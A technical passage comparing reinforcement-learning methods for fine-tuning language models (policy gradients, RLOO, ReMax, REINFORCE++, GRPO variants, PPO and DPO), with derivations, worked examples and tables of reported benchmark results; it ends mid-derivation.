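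Other evidence is indirect. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Munos and colleagues that pairwise models can predict preferences more accurately than Bradley–Terry reward models. But a model that is given both responses together might do better for other reasons, such as detecting the one fact on which they differ. Swamy and colleagues cite high rates of disagreement between annotators, but people can disagree often without producing a cycle. If 51% of annotators prefer A to B and 49% prefer B to A, they disagree about as much as possible, yet a reward model can represent that split accurately.

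Munos and colleagues compared 14 summarisation policies with one another, which provides a small test of whether preferences form cycles. The win rates give an almost perfect ranking. The only cycles are among four nearly tied policies, none of which beats another more than about 51% of the time. These win rates are averages over many prompts with an AI judge, so they could hide cycles among the responses to a single prompt. But the results show no sign that cycles matter for deciding which policy is better.

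### What pairwise judging costs

Comparing every pair in a group of G responses takes G(G − 1)/2 judgements, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The table compares the number of judge calls per prompt.

| Way of judging | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model, one response at a time | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Every pair, one order | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 | 240 | 4,032 |
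| Random pairs, both orders (Cao and colleagues) | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| General preference model | 8 | 16 | 64 |

Comparing every pair is practical with a judge as small as PairRM and a group of eight responses. It would probably take more compute than generating the responses if the judge were a large language model and each group had 64 responses, the number per question that DeepSeek used for GRPO.

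Cao and colleagues avoid the quadratic growth by comparing each response with only one other, so its reward depends heavily on which response it is paired with. A good response paired with the best one in its group gets a negative reward. Comparing each response with a larger fixed number of others would reduce this noise and still keep the number of comparisons proportional to G. The general preference model processes each response only once to get every comparison, but it assumes that a few planes can capture people's preferences.

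Developers can get pairwise learning from GRPO by using groups of two responses. Vojnovic and Yun note that normalisation then leaves only which response won.

### Whether a Nash policy is the right goal when people disagree

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy reflects a divided population better than a reward maximiser does. In a version of their example, 35% of people prefer A to B, 35% prefer B to C and 30% prefer C to A, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. The Nash policy without a penalty outputs A 35% of the time, B 30% and C 35%. A reward model scores A slightly higher than the others, so the reward maximiser always outputs A. If the group that prefers C to A grew to slightly more than a third, the reward maximiser would switch to always outputting C, while the Nash policy would hardly change.

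Much of this contrast comes from leaving out the KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response equally often, the optimal policy for the fitted rewards gives A 45% of the time, B 32% and C 23%. It spreads its responses less evenly than the Nash policy, but is far from always giving A.

A Nash policy also doesn't protect minorities in general, although Swamy and colleagues argue that it never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. If 51% of people prefer A to B and 49% prefer B to A, then without a penalty, the only equilibrium is to give A every time. If the split is exactly even, every policy is an equilibrium, including the one that always gives A. The Nash policy mixes its responses when the majorities form a cycle, and otherwise it follows the majority, however narrow. It also ignores how much people care, so a slight preference among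 51% outweighs a serious objection from 49%.

Even when preferences form a cycle, randomising may be a poor way to serve people who want different things. In the example of three people with consistent but conflicting rankings, the Nash policy gives each person their favourite response only a third of the time. A model conditioned on the user's identity could give each person their favourite every time, and a separate reward for each person would represent their preferences without any cycle.

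## The case for keeping PPO, GRPO and simpler policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods sample responses, score them and change the parameters in the direction that raises the average score. They don't need a Bradley–Terry model, an implicit reward or an equilibrium. Their defenders want to keep this direct approach, and some think PPO needs simplifying rather than replacing.

The derivation takes one line. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

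$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Developers want to raise the expected score of a model's responses. Averaging r∇log π over sampled responses, where r is each response's score, estimates the gradient of that quantity. Williams published this estimator, REINFORCE, in 1992. Every response contributes in proportion to its score.

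Policy-gradient methods can use scores from any source, and their prompts need no preference labels. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) count this as an advantage over offline DPO in *ReMax*. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO raised a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62% using the benchmark's own training questions and scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Online DPO can also use unlabelled prompts, so this is an advantage only over offline DPO.

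### A falling DPO loss with a falling reward

Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledged that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example where lowering the loss also lowers the expected reward. Three responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can't make A more likely without making B less likely. It starts at θ = 0, with each response equally likely, and nearly all the comparisons in the data are between A and C.

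The DPO loss is lowest at θ = 1/β, where A's implicit reward is 1 higher than C's, matching the difference in their actual rewards. With β = 1, the probability of A rises from 33% to 67% and that of B, the best response, falls to 9%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, but the average reward also falls, from 2.00 to 1.85. A policy gradient would decrease θ from the start. Under the same restriction, the best policy for the KL-regularised objective produces B about two thirds of the time and has an average reward of 2.42.

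The single parameter represents a real limitation, since a language model can't set each response's probability separately. But the example also depends on very unbalanced data. If the starting policy generated the pairs, all three would be equally common, and the first DPO update would move θ in the right direction.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the DPO loss, like GVPO's, doesn't limit the probability of responses that are missing from the data. In the paper's example, a policy can minimise the loss while giving such a response 90% of the time, even though the reference policy never gives it. PPO would avoid this policy because its KL penalty would be infinite. Online DPO would at least sample the response and compare it with another.

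Li and colleagues prove that their version of the policy gradient converges, on average, to a point where the gradient is zero, but that point may be only a local optimum. PPO's gradient also stops being exact once PPO takes several steps on the same batch or relies on an inaccurate critic.

### What a critic adds

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. A critic can, in principle, assign credit to individual tokens. Suppose a long solution goes wrong at a single token and gets a final reward of 0. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.7 before that token and 0.1 after it, the drop shows where the error occurred.

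With λ = 0 in PPO's advantage formula (and γ = 1), the wrong token gets an advantage of −0.6, the last token gets −0.1, and the others get zero. With λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so every token up to and including the mistake gets −0.7 and every later token gets −0.1. So the critic isolates the mistake only when λ is well below 1, and then the update depends more on the critic's predictions than on the actual reward.

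Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested this trade-off in *Back to Basics* by training Llama 7B on dialogues with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward increased with λ. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning usually starts from a random policy with noisy gradients, so it is worth accepting some bias to reduce the noise. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so there is less noise to remove.

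That test used short conversational answers, where credit for single tokens probably matters least. The evidence here doesn't show that a critic helps more with long reasoning, though one would expect it to. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve competition mathematics with Python tools. PPO averaged 21.9%, GRPO 22.6% and their own method, which has no critic, 24.1%.

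### RLOO and the leave-one-out baseline

Ahmadian and colleagues also found that PPO's clip took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and that removing both the clip and the importance ratio slightly improved the reward. They then treated the whole response as a single action, because the reward model scores only complete responses and each new token changes the context in a fully predictable way. These changes reduce PPO to REINFORCE with a baseline.

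Subtracting a baseline b leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the response in question, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

A good baseline reduces noise, and the best guide to a prompt's typical reward is the other responses to it. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) therefore uses

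$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,\qquad R_i=r(x,y_i)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

The responses are independent draws, so the average of the others satisfies the condition. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) derives RLOO from Williams's estimator in the same way.

In the four-response example, the penalty is zero at the start of training. The other three responses have an average reward of 0.23, so the advantage of y₁ is 1.0 − 0.23 = 0.77. The remaining advantages are 0.23, −0.17 and −0.83.

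GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the condition but does no harm because it only multiplies every RLOO advantage by the same factor, (G − 1)/G. For y₁, this gives 0.575. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the two advantages as closely related and attributes the practical difference between the methods mainly to where they apply the KL penalty and whether they use clipping.

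RLOO is also closely related to the regression methods. Under π*, the penalised reward R is 0.60 for every response in the example, so all the RLOO advantages are zero. In general, RLOO's advantage is proportional to R_i minus the group's average R, which is GVPO's weight. RLOO and GVPO therefore update the model in the same direction when they use fresh samples and the same reference policy.

The table gives the win rates that Ahmadian and colleagues measured, with GPT-4 comparing each model's responses with those in the dataset.

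| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO's large lead over PPO on Llama 7B is probably not a fair measure of PPO, because the PPO run seems to have failed. The PPO model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO.

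A comparison with RAFT, which fine-tunes the model on only the best of its sampled responses, is more convincing because both methods had the same samples. With two responses per prompt, RLOO's win rate averaged 61.3% and RAFT's 56.1%. With four, the figures were 61.9% and 59.5%. Adding a lot of noise to the rewards also hurt RAFT's performance more, since noise easily changes which response ranks highest. These results support the claim that the lower-ranked responses are worth training on.

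### ReMax and REINFORCE++

RLOO needs at least two samples per prompt. Li and colleagues' method, ReMax, needs one sample and one greedy response, which the model produces by always choosing its most probable next token. The advantage is the difference between their rewards:

$$A=r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{greedy}})$$

The greedy response doesn't depend on the random draw, so this baseline also leaves the average gradient unchanged. Li and colleagues wanted a baseline for each prompt because rewards vary widely. In one batch, rewards ranged from −14.25 to 7.25, partly because a good short story and a good answer to a factual question can get very different scores.

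If y₂ is the greedy response in the example, the four possible samples have advantages of 0.4, 0, −0.3 and −0.8. Once y₁ becomes the greedy response, its advantage is zero, and the policy learns only from the negative advantages of the others. In a simple case with two possible responses, Li and colleagues prove that the baseline reduces noise as long as the better response has a probability of at most 50%. Above 50%, the baseline may increase noise. They consider this acceptable because further training at that point risks over-optimising the reward.

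In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained on dialogues, and GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model. ReMax won 81.4% of the time, PPO 78.3% and offline DPO 68.3%. Starting ReMax from the DPO model raised the win rate to 84.7%, so the two methods can also work in sequence.

Hu and colleagues' REINFORCE++ takes its baseline from the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. In its simplest form, it samples one response per prompt, subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, and standardises the results:

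$$A^{\text{norm}}=\frac{A-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

It keeps PPO's clip. Sampling one response per prompt lets developers cover more prompts for the same amount of generation, but the baseline doesn't account for differences in difficulty between prompts. If the batch averaged 1.5, even y₁ would have a negative advantage, while a mediocre answer to an easier prompt could have a positive one. For reasoning and tool use, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend a second version, which subtracts the group mean first and then standardises across the batch. This version beat PPO on mathematics with tools.

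For ordinary chat, the choice of baseline seems to matter little. On a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, a Llama 3 8B model scored 46.8 with GRPO, 46.7 with single-sample REINFORCE++, 45.1 with ReMax and 44.6 with RLOO. GRPO and RLOO used four responses per prompt.

### Faults in GRPO and their repairs

GRPO's group mean is harmless, but three of its other features change the update in ways that the policy gradient doesn't justify.

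GRPO divides each response's loss by the response's length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token of the longer answer gets a tenth of the weight. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and among correct answers it favours the short ones. The gradient of the expected reward contains no such factor. Dr. GRPO, introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025), divides every response's loss by the same constant instead. DAPO (Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds up the losses of all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens, so every token counts equally whichever response it belongs to.

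GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the policy gives 16 answers to a problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before the division, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 8 if half the answers are correct and 1.9 if only one is. After it, they add up to 16 and 7.7. The division therefore raises the weight of a problem with one correct answer from 23% to 48% of the weight of an evenly split one, and does the same for a problem with only one wrong answer. Dr. GRPO also removes this division, which makes its advantage the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor.

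Hu and colleagues add that the standard deviation depends on the same rewards as the numerator, which biases the estimate. When all rewards in a group are similar, tiny differences count as much as large ones, as in GIFT, so noise in a reward model's scores can become a full-strength signal. Hu and colleagues overstate this problem when they warn that the advantage "explodes", because no member of a group of eight can be more than 2.65 standard deviations from the mean.

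Dividing by the standard deviation of a large batch avoids this, because that number is nearly constant and so changes only the step size. Hu and colleagues trained a model on just 30 competition problems. With GRPO, it solved 95% of them but none of the next year's problems at the first attempt. With batch-wide standardisation, it solved 71% of the training problems and 2.5% of the new ones. Given sixteen attempts at each new problem, it solved 0.4% with GRPO and 40% with batch-wide standardisation. Training on 30 problems is an extreme test, however. In a more normal run on a larger mathematics dataset, GRPO was one point ahead on familiar problems (73% to 72%) and one to two points behind on two less familiar sets. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a 16,000-GPU-hour study that found batch-wide standardisation only "slightly superior".

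The remaining fault is in the importance ratio, and it appears only when GRPO takes several updates per batch. The reward belongs to the whole response, so an exact correction for stale samples would use the response's ratio, which is the product of its token ratios. GRPO instead weights each token by its own ratio. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, every token ratio is 1.01, well inside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the whole response is about 21,000 times as likely as it was under the old policy.

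Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team proposed in 2025, uses one ratio for the response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO clips this ratio, so it keeps or drops each response whole. The exponent makes s_i the geometric mean of the token ratios, 1.01 in the example, and the clip range has to be much narrower than GRPO's. With an upper limit of 1.0004, a response of 1,000 tokens could become about 1.5 times as likely before the clip took effect. The exact correction would be the full product of the token ratios, which GSPO doesn't use either. That product varies so much that it would swamp the gradient with noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute GRPO's instability to such ratios and give their absence from GVPO as a reason to switch.

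| Method | Length division | Standard deviation | Importance ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | Each response's length | Group | Per token |
| Dr. GRPO | Constant | None | Per token |
| DAPO | Total tokens in the group | Group | Per token |
| GSPO | Each response's length | Group | Per response |
| RLOO | None | None | None |

No single repair covers everything. GSPO's gradient still contains the division by length, and DAPO still divides by the group's standard deviation.

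DAPO also replaces prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, so that every prompt in the batch contributes to the gradient. It raises the upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28 while leaving the lower one at 0.8. Under the usual limit, a token's probability can rise from 1% to only 1.2% in one round, which makes it hard for the policy to learn unusual but successful choices.

### The 2024 comparisons of PPO with DPO

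Two studies from 2024 were long the main evidence for preferring PPO. Xu and colleagues tested offline DPO and iterative DPO (DPO-Iter).

In dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge, their PPO model beat the offline DPO model 42% to 30%, and the rest were ties. It beat DPO-Iter 36% to 28%, but with only 100 prompts that margin could easily be chance. On a safety dataset, Llama 2 7B gave safe responses 95.8% of the time with offline DPO, 99.9% with DPO-Iter and 99.5% with PPO. The PPO model's answers were clearly more helpful than those of either DPO model.

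The gap was widest on programming. The table gives results for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. For APPS, a set of programming problems, the score is how often at least one of five programs was correct. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
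| Offline DPO | – | – | 0.0% |
| DPO-Iter | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

Test cases labelled the programs almost perfectly, so bad labels can't explain DPO's failure. But the two methods were trained differently. PPO ran for 16 epochs and DPO for one, because the DPO models had got worse with training. On APPS, DPO-Iter drew its samples from the base model, and when all five programs for a problem were wrong, it used a solution from the dataset as the winner. Such pairs teach the model to prefer text it would not have generated, which is the problem online DPO is supposed to avoid.

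PPO also needed careful tuning to win. With a batch size of 64 and no standardisation of advantages, it scored 18.0% on the introductory problems, less than half the model's score before PPO. Standardising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one to 44.4%. The critic can't have done much to pinpoint mistakes, since Xu and colleagues set λ to 1.

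*Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested only offline DPO, but controlled the data more tightly. The researchers used both methods to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of five preference datasets. DPO trained directly on the comparisons, while PPO used the same prompts and a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, a small but statistically significant difference. It scored 2.9 points higher on programming, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

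PPO's safety gain over DPO comes from a single dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO on average. The data also mattered much more than the algorithm, since DPO's overall score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets.

In this study, PPO trained on fresh responses and DPO didn't, so the 0.7-point difference could come from the sampling as easily as from the policy gradient. Xu and colleagues' iterative runs reduce the difference in sampling, but they refreshed the samples between rounds of training rather than every few updates. Neither study tested the online DPO that Lanchantin and colleagues later found to be about as good as GRPO.

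## Whether the methods pursue the same objective

Two training methods are equivalent in a strong sense if they make the same update from the same samples, and in a weaker sense if they make different updates but stop at the same policy. Regression and the policy gradient are equivalent in the strong sense as long as the samples come from the current policy. GRPO and DPO are generally not equivalent in either sense, despite a well-known claim that one is really the other.

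### Regression on fresh samples

As for RLOO, write R for the penalised reward, r − β log(π_θ/π_ref). The gradient of the KL-regularised objective J is then

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

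The subtracted expectation is zero for the same reason that a constant baseline drops out.

GVPO's loss is half the sum of squared deviations of h − r from its group mean. Since h − r is just −R, differentiating the loss gives

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{GVPO}}=\beta\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

RLOO's update is the same sum divided by G − 1. On any batch of fresh samples, GVPO's update is therefore β(G − 1) times RLOO's, and its average is β(G − 1)∇J. REBEL's average update is 4β∇J when both responses are drawn from the current policy. These differences in scale should matter little, because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely cancels constant factors in the gradient.

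The identity holds only if both sides use the same reference policy and the update treats the sampled responses as fixed data. Wang's derivation of GIFT violates the second condition by differentiating through the sampling.

Online DPO has nearly the same gradient when reward differences are small and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its weight on a pair is then β(σ(r − r′) − σ(h − h′)), which is roughly β/4 times the difference in penalised reward. For y₁ and y₄ at the start of training, the exact weight is 0.27β and the approximation gives 0.30β. With a reward difference of 4, the exact weight is 0.48β and the approximation gives 1.00β, so DPO gives large differences much less weight than regression does.

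### Regression on stale samples

Now suppose an older policy μ generated the responses. A policy gradient that multiplies each term by the response's full importance ratio, π_θ/μ, still averages to ∇J. The regression update has no such ratio, and its average is no longer proportional to ∇J.

In the four-response example with β = 0.5, suppose the samples come from the reference policy, which gives each response 25% of the time, while the current policy gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The penalised rewards are 0.77, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.26, which average 0.57 under the current policy but 0.49 under the reference policy. y₂ would therefore get a weight of −0.06 in a large group of samples from the current policy, but +0.02 in a large group from the reference policy.

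Both sets of weights are zero at π*, where every penalised reward is 0.60. The two methods therefore follow different paths to the same optimum, provided the model can represent it.

If the model can't represent the optimal policy, the methods can converge to different policies. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a single parameter controls the probabilities of three responses, of which B is the best. With β = 1, regression on fresh samples converges to the same policy as the policy gradient, which chooses B about two thirds of the time and earns an average reward of 2.42. Regression on samples from the starting policy converges to one that chooses B 51% of the time and earns an average of 2.20. It weights errors on all three responses equally, whereas regression on fresh samples gives most weight to errors on the responses that the current policy favours.

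If no reward function explains the preferences, DPO's optimum can depend on the sampling policy, even when the model can represent any distribution. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the optimum is unique for a given reference policy and a sampling policy that covers every response, but that it generally has no closed form.

### GRPO's stationary policies

To find where GRPO stops, Vojnovic and Yun look for stationary policies. These are policies that remain optimal for GRPO's objective when they generate the samples themselves. The analysis ignores clipping and treats each response as a single action. Write a(y) for the average advantage of response y in a group whose other members come from the same policy. Every response that a stationary policy produces then satisfies

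$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-a(y)/\beta}$$

The KL-regularised optimum multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. GRPO's optimum differs because of how GRPO scales the reward and because of the gradient of its KL estimator.

In a large group, a(y) is (r − r̄)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the policy. Dividing the reward by σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. As the policy concentrates on a few good responses, σ shrinks, and so does the effective penalty.

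The problem with the KL estimator is subtler. GRPO's estimate, u − log u − 1 with u = π_ref/π_θ, averages to the true KL divergence when the samples come from π_θ. But GRPO differentiates the estimate on samples that it treats as fixed, so the gradient leaves out how a change in the policy would change the samples. The average of what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(1-u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

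This is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. (Vojnovic and Yun call this one the reverse KL divergence, but many papers use that name for the standard penalty.)

GRPO's penalty does little to stop a favoured response from becoming more and more likely, but it strongly discourages losing responses that the reference model would give. When a response is ten times as likely as under the reference model, the standard penalty gives it a weight of −2.3β and GRPO's gives it −0.9β. At a thousand times, the standard weight grows to −6.9β, but GRPO's only reaches −1.0β. When a response is a tenth as likely, the standard penalty gives it +2.3β and GRPO's gives it +9β.

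Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting both features restores the exponential form. The corrections are to drop the division by σ from the reward term and to multiply the KL estimate by the importance ratio before differentiating, so that the penalty's gradient includes the effect of the change in sampling. The table gives the results of their formulas for the four-response example with β = 0.5 and very large groups.

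| Version of GRPO | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 86% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| No division by σ | 57% | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Standard KL gradient | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both changes | 56% | 25% | 14% | 5% |

The scaling matters most here. Without it, GRPO is already close to π*, though it gives the worst response almost twice as often. Correcting only the KL gradient makes the result worse. The effective penalty shrinks with σ, and the standard KL gradient is too weak to keep the other responses alive. (In finite groups, both changes together leave a factor of 1 − 1/G on the reward, which is negligible for the 64 responses that DeepSeek used.)

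Scaling also makes GRPO insensitive to the size of the reward difference when there are only two possible answers. Suppose they are equally likely under the reference, their rewards differ by 0.01, and β is 0.04, the value used in DeepSeek's original run. The KL-regularised optimum gives the better answer 56% of the time. GRPO's stationary policy gives it more than 99.9% of the time with large groups and 98% with groups of two, and both of GRPO's figures would be the same if the rewards differed by 1.

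Training cannot always find a stationary policy. With two possible answers and β = 0.1, GRPO's large-group formula gives the better answer a probability of at least 99%, even if its probability under the reference policy is one in a million, but a real run would almost certainly never sample that answer.

GRPO also applies its penalty token by token, which causes a further mismatch. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) points out that an early token affects the KL penalty on later tokens. Its weight in the gradient of the KL-regularised objective therefore includes the log ratios of all later tokens, but GRPO's local penalty counts only the token itself. If a token has a log ratio of 0.1 and the next 50 tokens have log ratios of 0.05 each, the token's penalty weight is 2.6β in the full gradient and 0.095β in GRPO.

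Yao and colleagues add the missing terms after computing the advantages. In their main large-model experiment on mathematics, this increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

### The arcsine objective

When rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO's scaling has a neat interpretation. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. The average reward is p, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and the average of r∇log π is ∇p. In a large group, without clipping, length division or a KL penalty, the average update for the prompt is

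$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big)$$

The last step applies the chain rule, using the fact that the derivative of 2 arcsin√p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). So GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin√p over prompts, whereas a plain policy gradient maximises the average of p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this result as part of a family of similar objectives. Fine-tuning only on correct samples roughly maximises log p, and dividing GRPO's advantages by the variance instead of the standard deviation would roughly maximise the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

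The arcsine function is steepest near 0 and 1. Suppose a model can raise its success rate either from 1% to 5% on one prompt or from 50% to 55% on another. The second improvement counts for more under the average success rate (five points against four), but the first counts for more under the arcsine objective (0.25 against 0.10). An improvement from 95% to 99% would also count for 0.25, so the arcsine objective favours easy prompts as much as hard ones.

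This seems to contradict Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, who describe GRPO as emphasising prompts on which the policy is most uncertain. (They are not the group that developed SPPO.) Both descriptions are correct. The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) multiplies ∇p, which is itself small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong:

$$\nabla_\theta p=p(1-p)\,\big(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\big)$$

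Here s̄⁺ and s̄⁻ are the averages of ∇log π over right and wrong answers. The whole update is therefore their difference multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 50%. GRPO still gives the most weight to prompts the model answers correctly half the time, but it reduces the weight of other prompts less than a plain policy gradient does.

In a sampled group with k right answers out of G, the multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* points out that this is also the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

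The next table gives the size of a prompt's average update relative to that of a prompt with p = 50%, assuming s̄⁺ − s̄⁻ is equally large for both. The column for groups of 16 uses Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups.

| Success rate p | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, groups of 16 | GRPO, very large groups | Correct samples only (log p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 20% | 198% |
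| 10% | 36% | 53% | 60% | 180% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% | 53% | 60% | 20% |
| 99% | 4% | 8% | 20% | 2% |

When a policy solves a prompt 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses usually contains only wrong answers and produces no update. GRPO therefore gives very hard prompts much less extra weight than the arcsine formula suggests. With two responses per group, the extra weight disappears. Davis and Recht's formula then reduces to p, the probability of a correct response, which is also the objective of a plain policy gradient.

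It is less clear whether any of this changes the final model. Davis and Recht point out that, for a single prompt, every increasing function of p peaks at the same point, and that a sufficiently flexible model trained to maximise any of them would answer every prompt correctly. They see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p. The choice matters when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another, and it affects how training proceeds.

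The function also matters when there is a KL penalty, because it then sets how much reward is worth a given amount of divergence. Yao and colleagues show that GRPO can't simply subtract the penalty from the reward, as PPO does. Subtracting it would change the group's mean and standard deviation, and therefore the objective.

### The proof that GRPO is not DPO

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2026) presents an algorithm, Opal, that tries to reduce a preference loss to a standard form. Opal counts two losses as equivalent if they reduce to the same form. If a loss can't be reduced, Opal produces a counterexample.

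The counterexample for GRPO uses the rewards of the four-response example. If y₁ and y₂ form a group on their own, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.2, so their advantages are +1 and −1, and the gap between them is 2.0. In the group of four, the standard deviation is 0.438, and the gap is

$$A_1-A_2=\frac{1.0-0.6}{0.438}\approx0.91$$

(Gaikwad rounds the standard deviation to 0.45 and gets 0.89.) The two responses and their rewards are the same in both groups, but GRPO pushes them apart more than twice as hard in the smaller one. In DPO, the margin for a pair depends only on the prompt and those two responses. Adding y₃ and y₄ to the batch would not change it, so no choice of β or reference policy can make DPO reproduce GRPO's behaviour.

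This proves that the updates differ, but dependence on the group doesn't necessarily mean a different optimum. RLOO's gap for y₁ and y₂ also changes, from 0.80 in the group of two to 0.53 in the group of four, yet its average update is exactly the KL-regularised policy gradient. In RLOO, changing the group size multiplies every gap by the same constant, whereas GRPO's multiplier depends on the rewards in the group. Vojnovic and Yun's analysis is needed to show that GRPO's final policy changes too.

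Opal's positive verdicts can also be misleading. It assigns SPPO and Nash-MD the same form as DPO because all three can be written in terms of the same margin between implicit rewards, but this doesn't account for what each algorithm trains the margin towards. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, with the same reference policy and β, the optimum for the fitted rewards produced C 78% of the time, while the regularised Nash equilibrium that Nash-MD approaches produced it about 36% of the time.

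### The claim that GRPO is "secretly" DPO

Wu and colleagues, in a paper subtitled "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", call a loss contrastive if its gradient raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, whatever the coefficients. They prove that the GRPO and DPO losses both qualify. The definition is so broad that RLOO and Dr. GRPO also satisfy it with right-or-wrong rewards.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) makes a more specific claim, that GRPO and DPO are "pairwise equivalent" up to positive weights. To see what this means, take a group with m right answers and n wrong ones, and write s for ∇log π. Each right answer has an advantage of √(n/m) and each wrong one −√(m/n). Ignoring clipping, length division and the KL term, GRPO's update is

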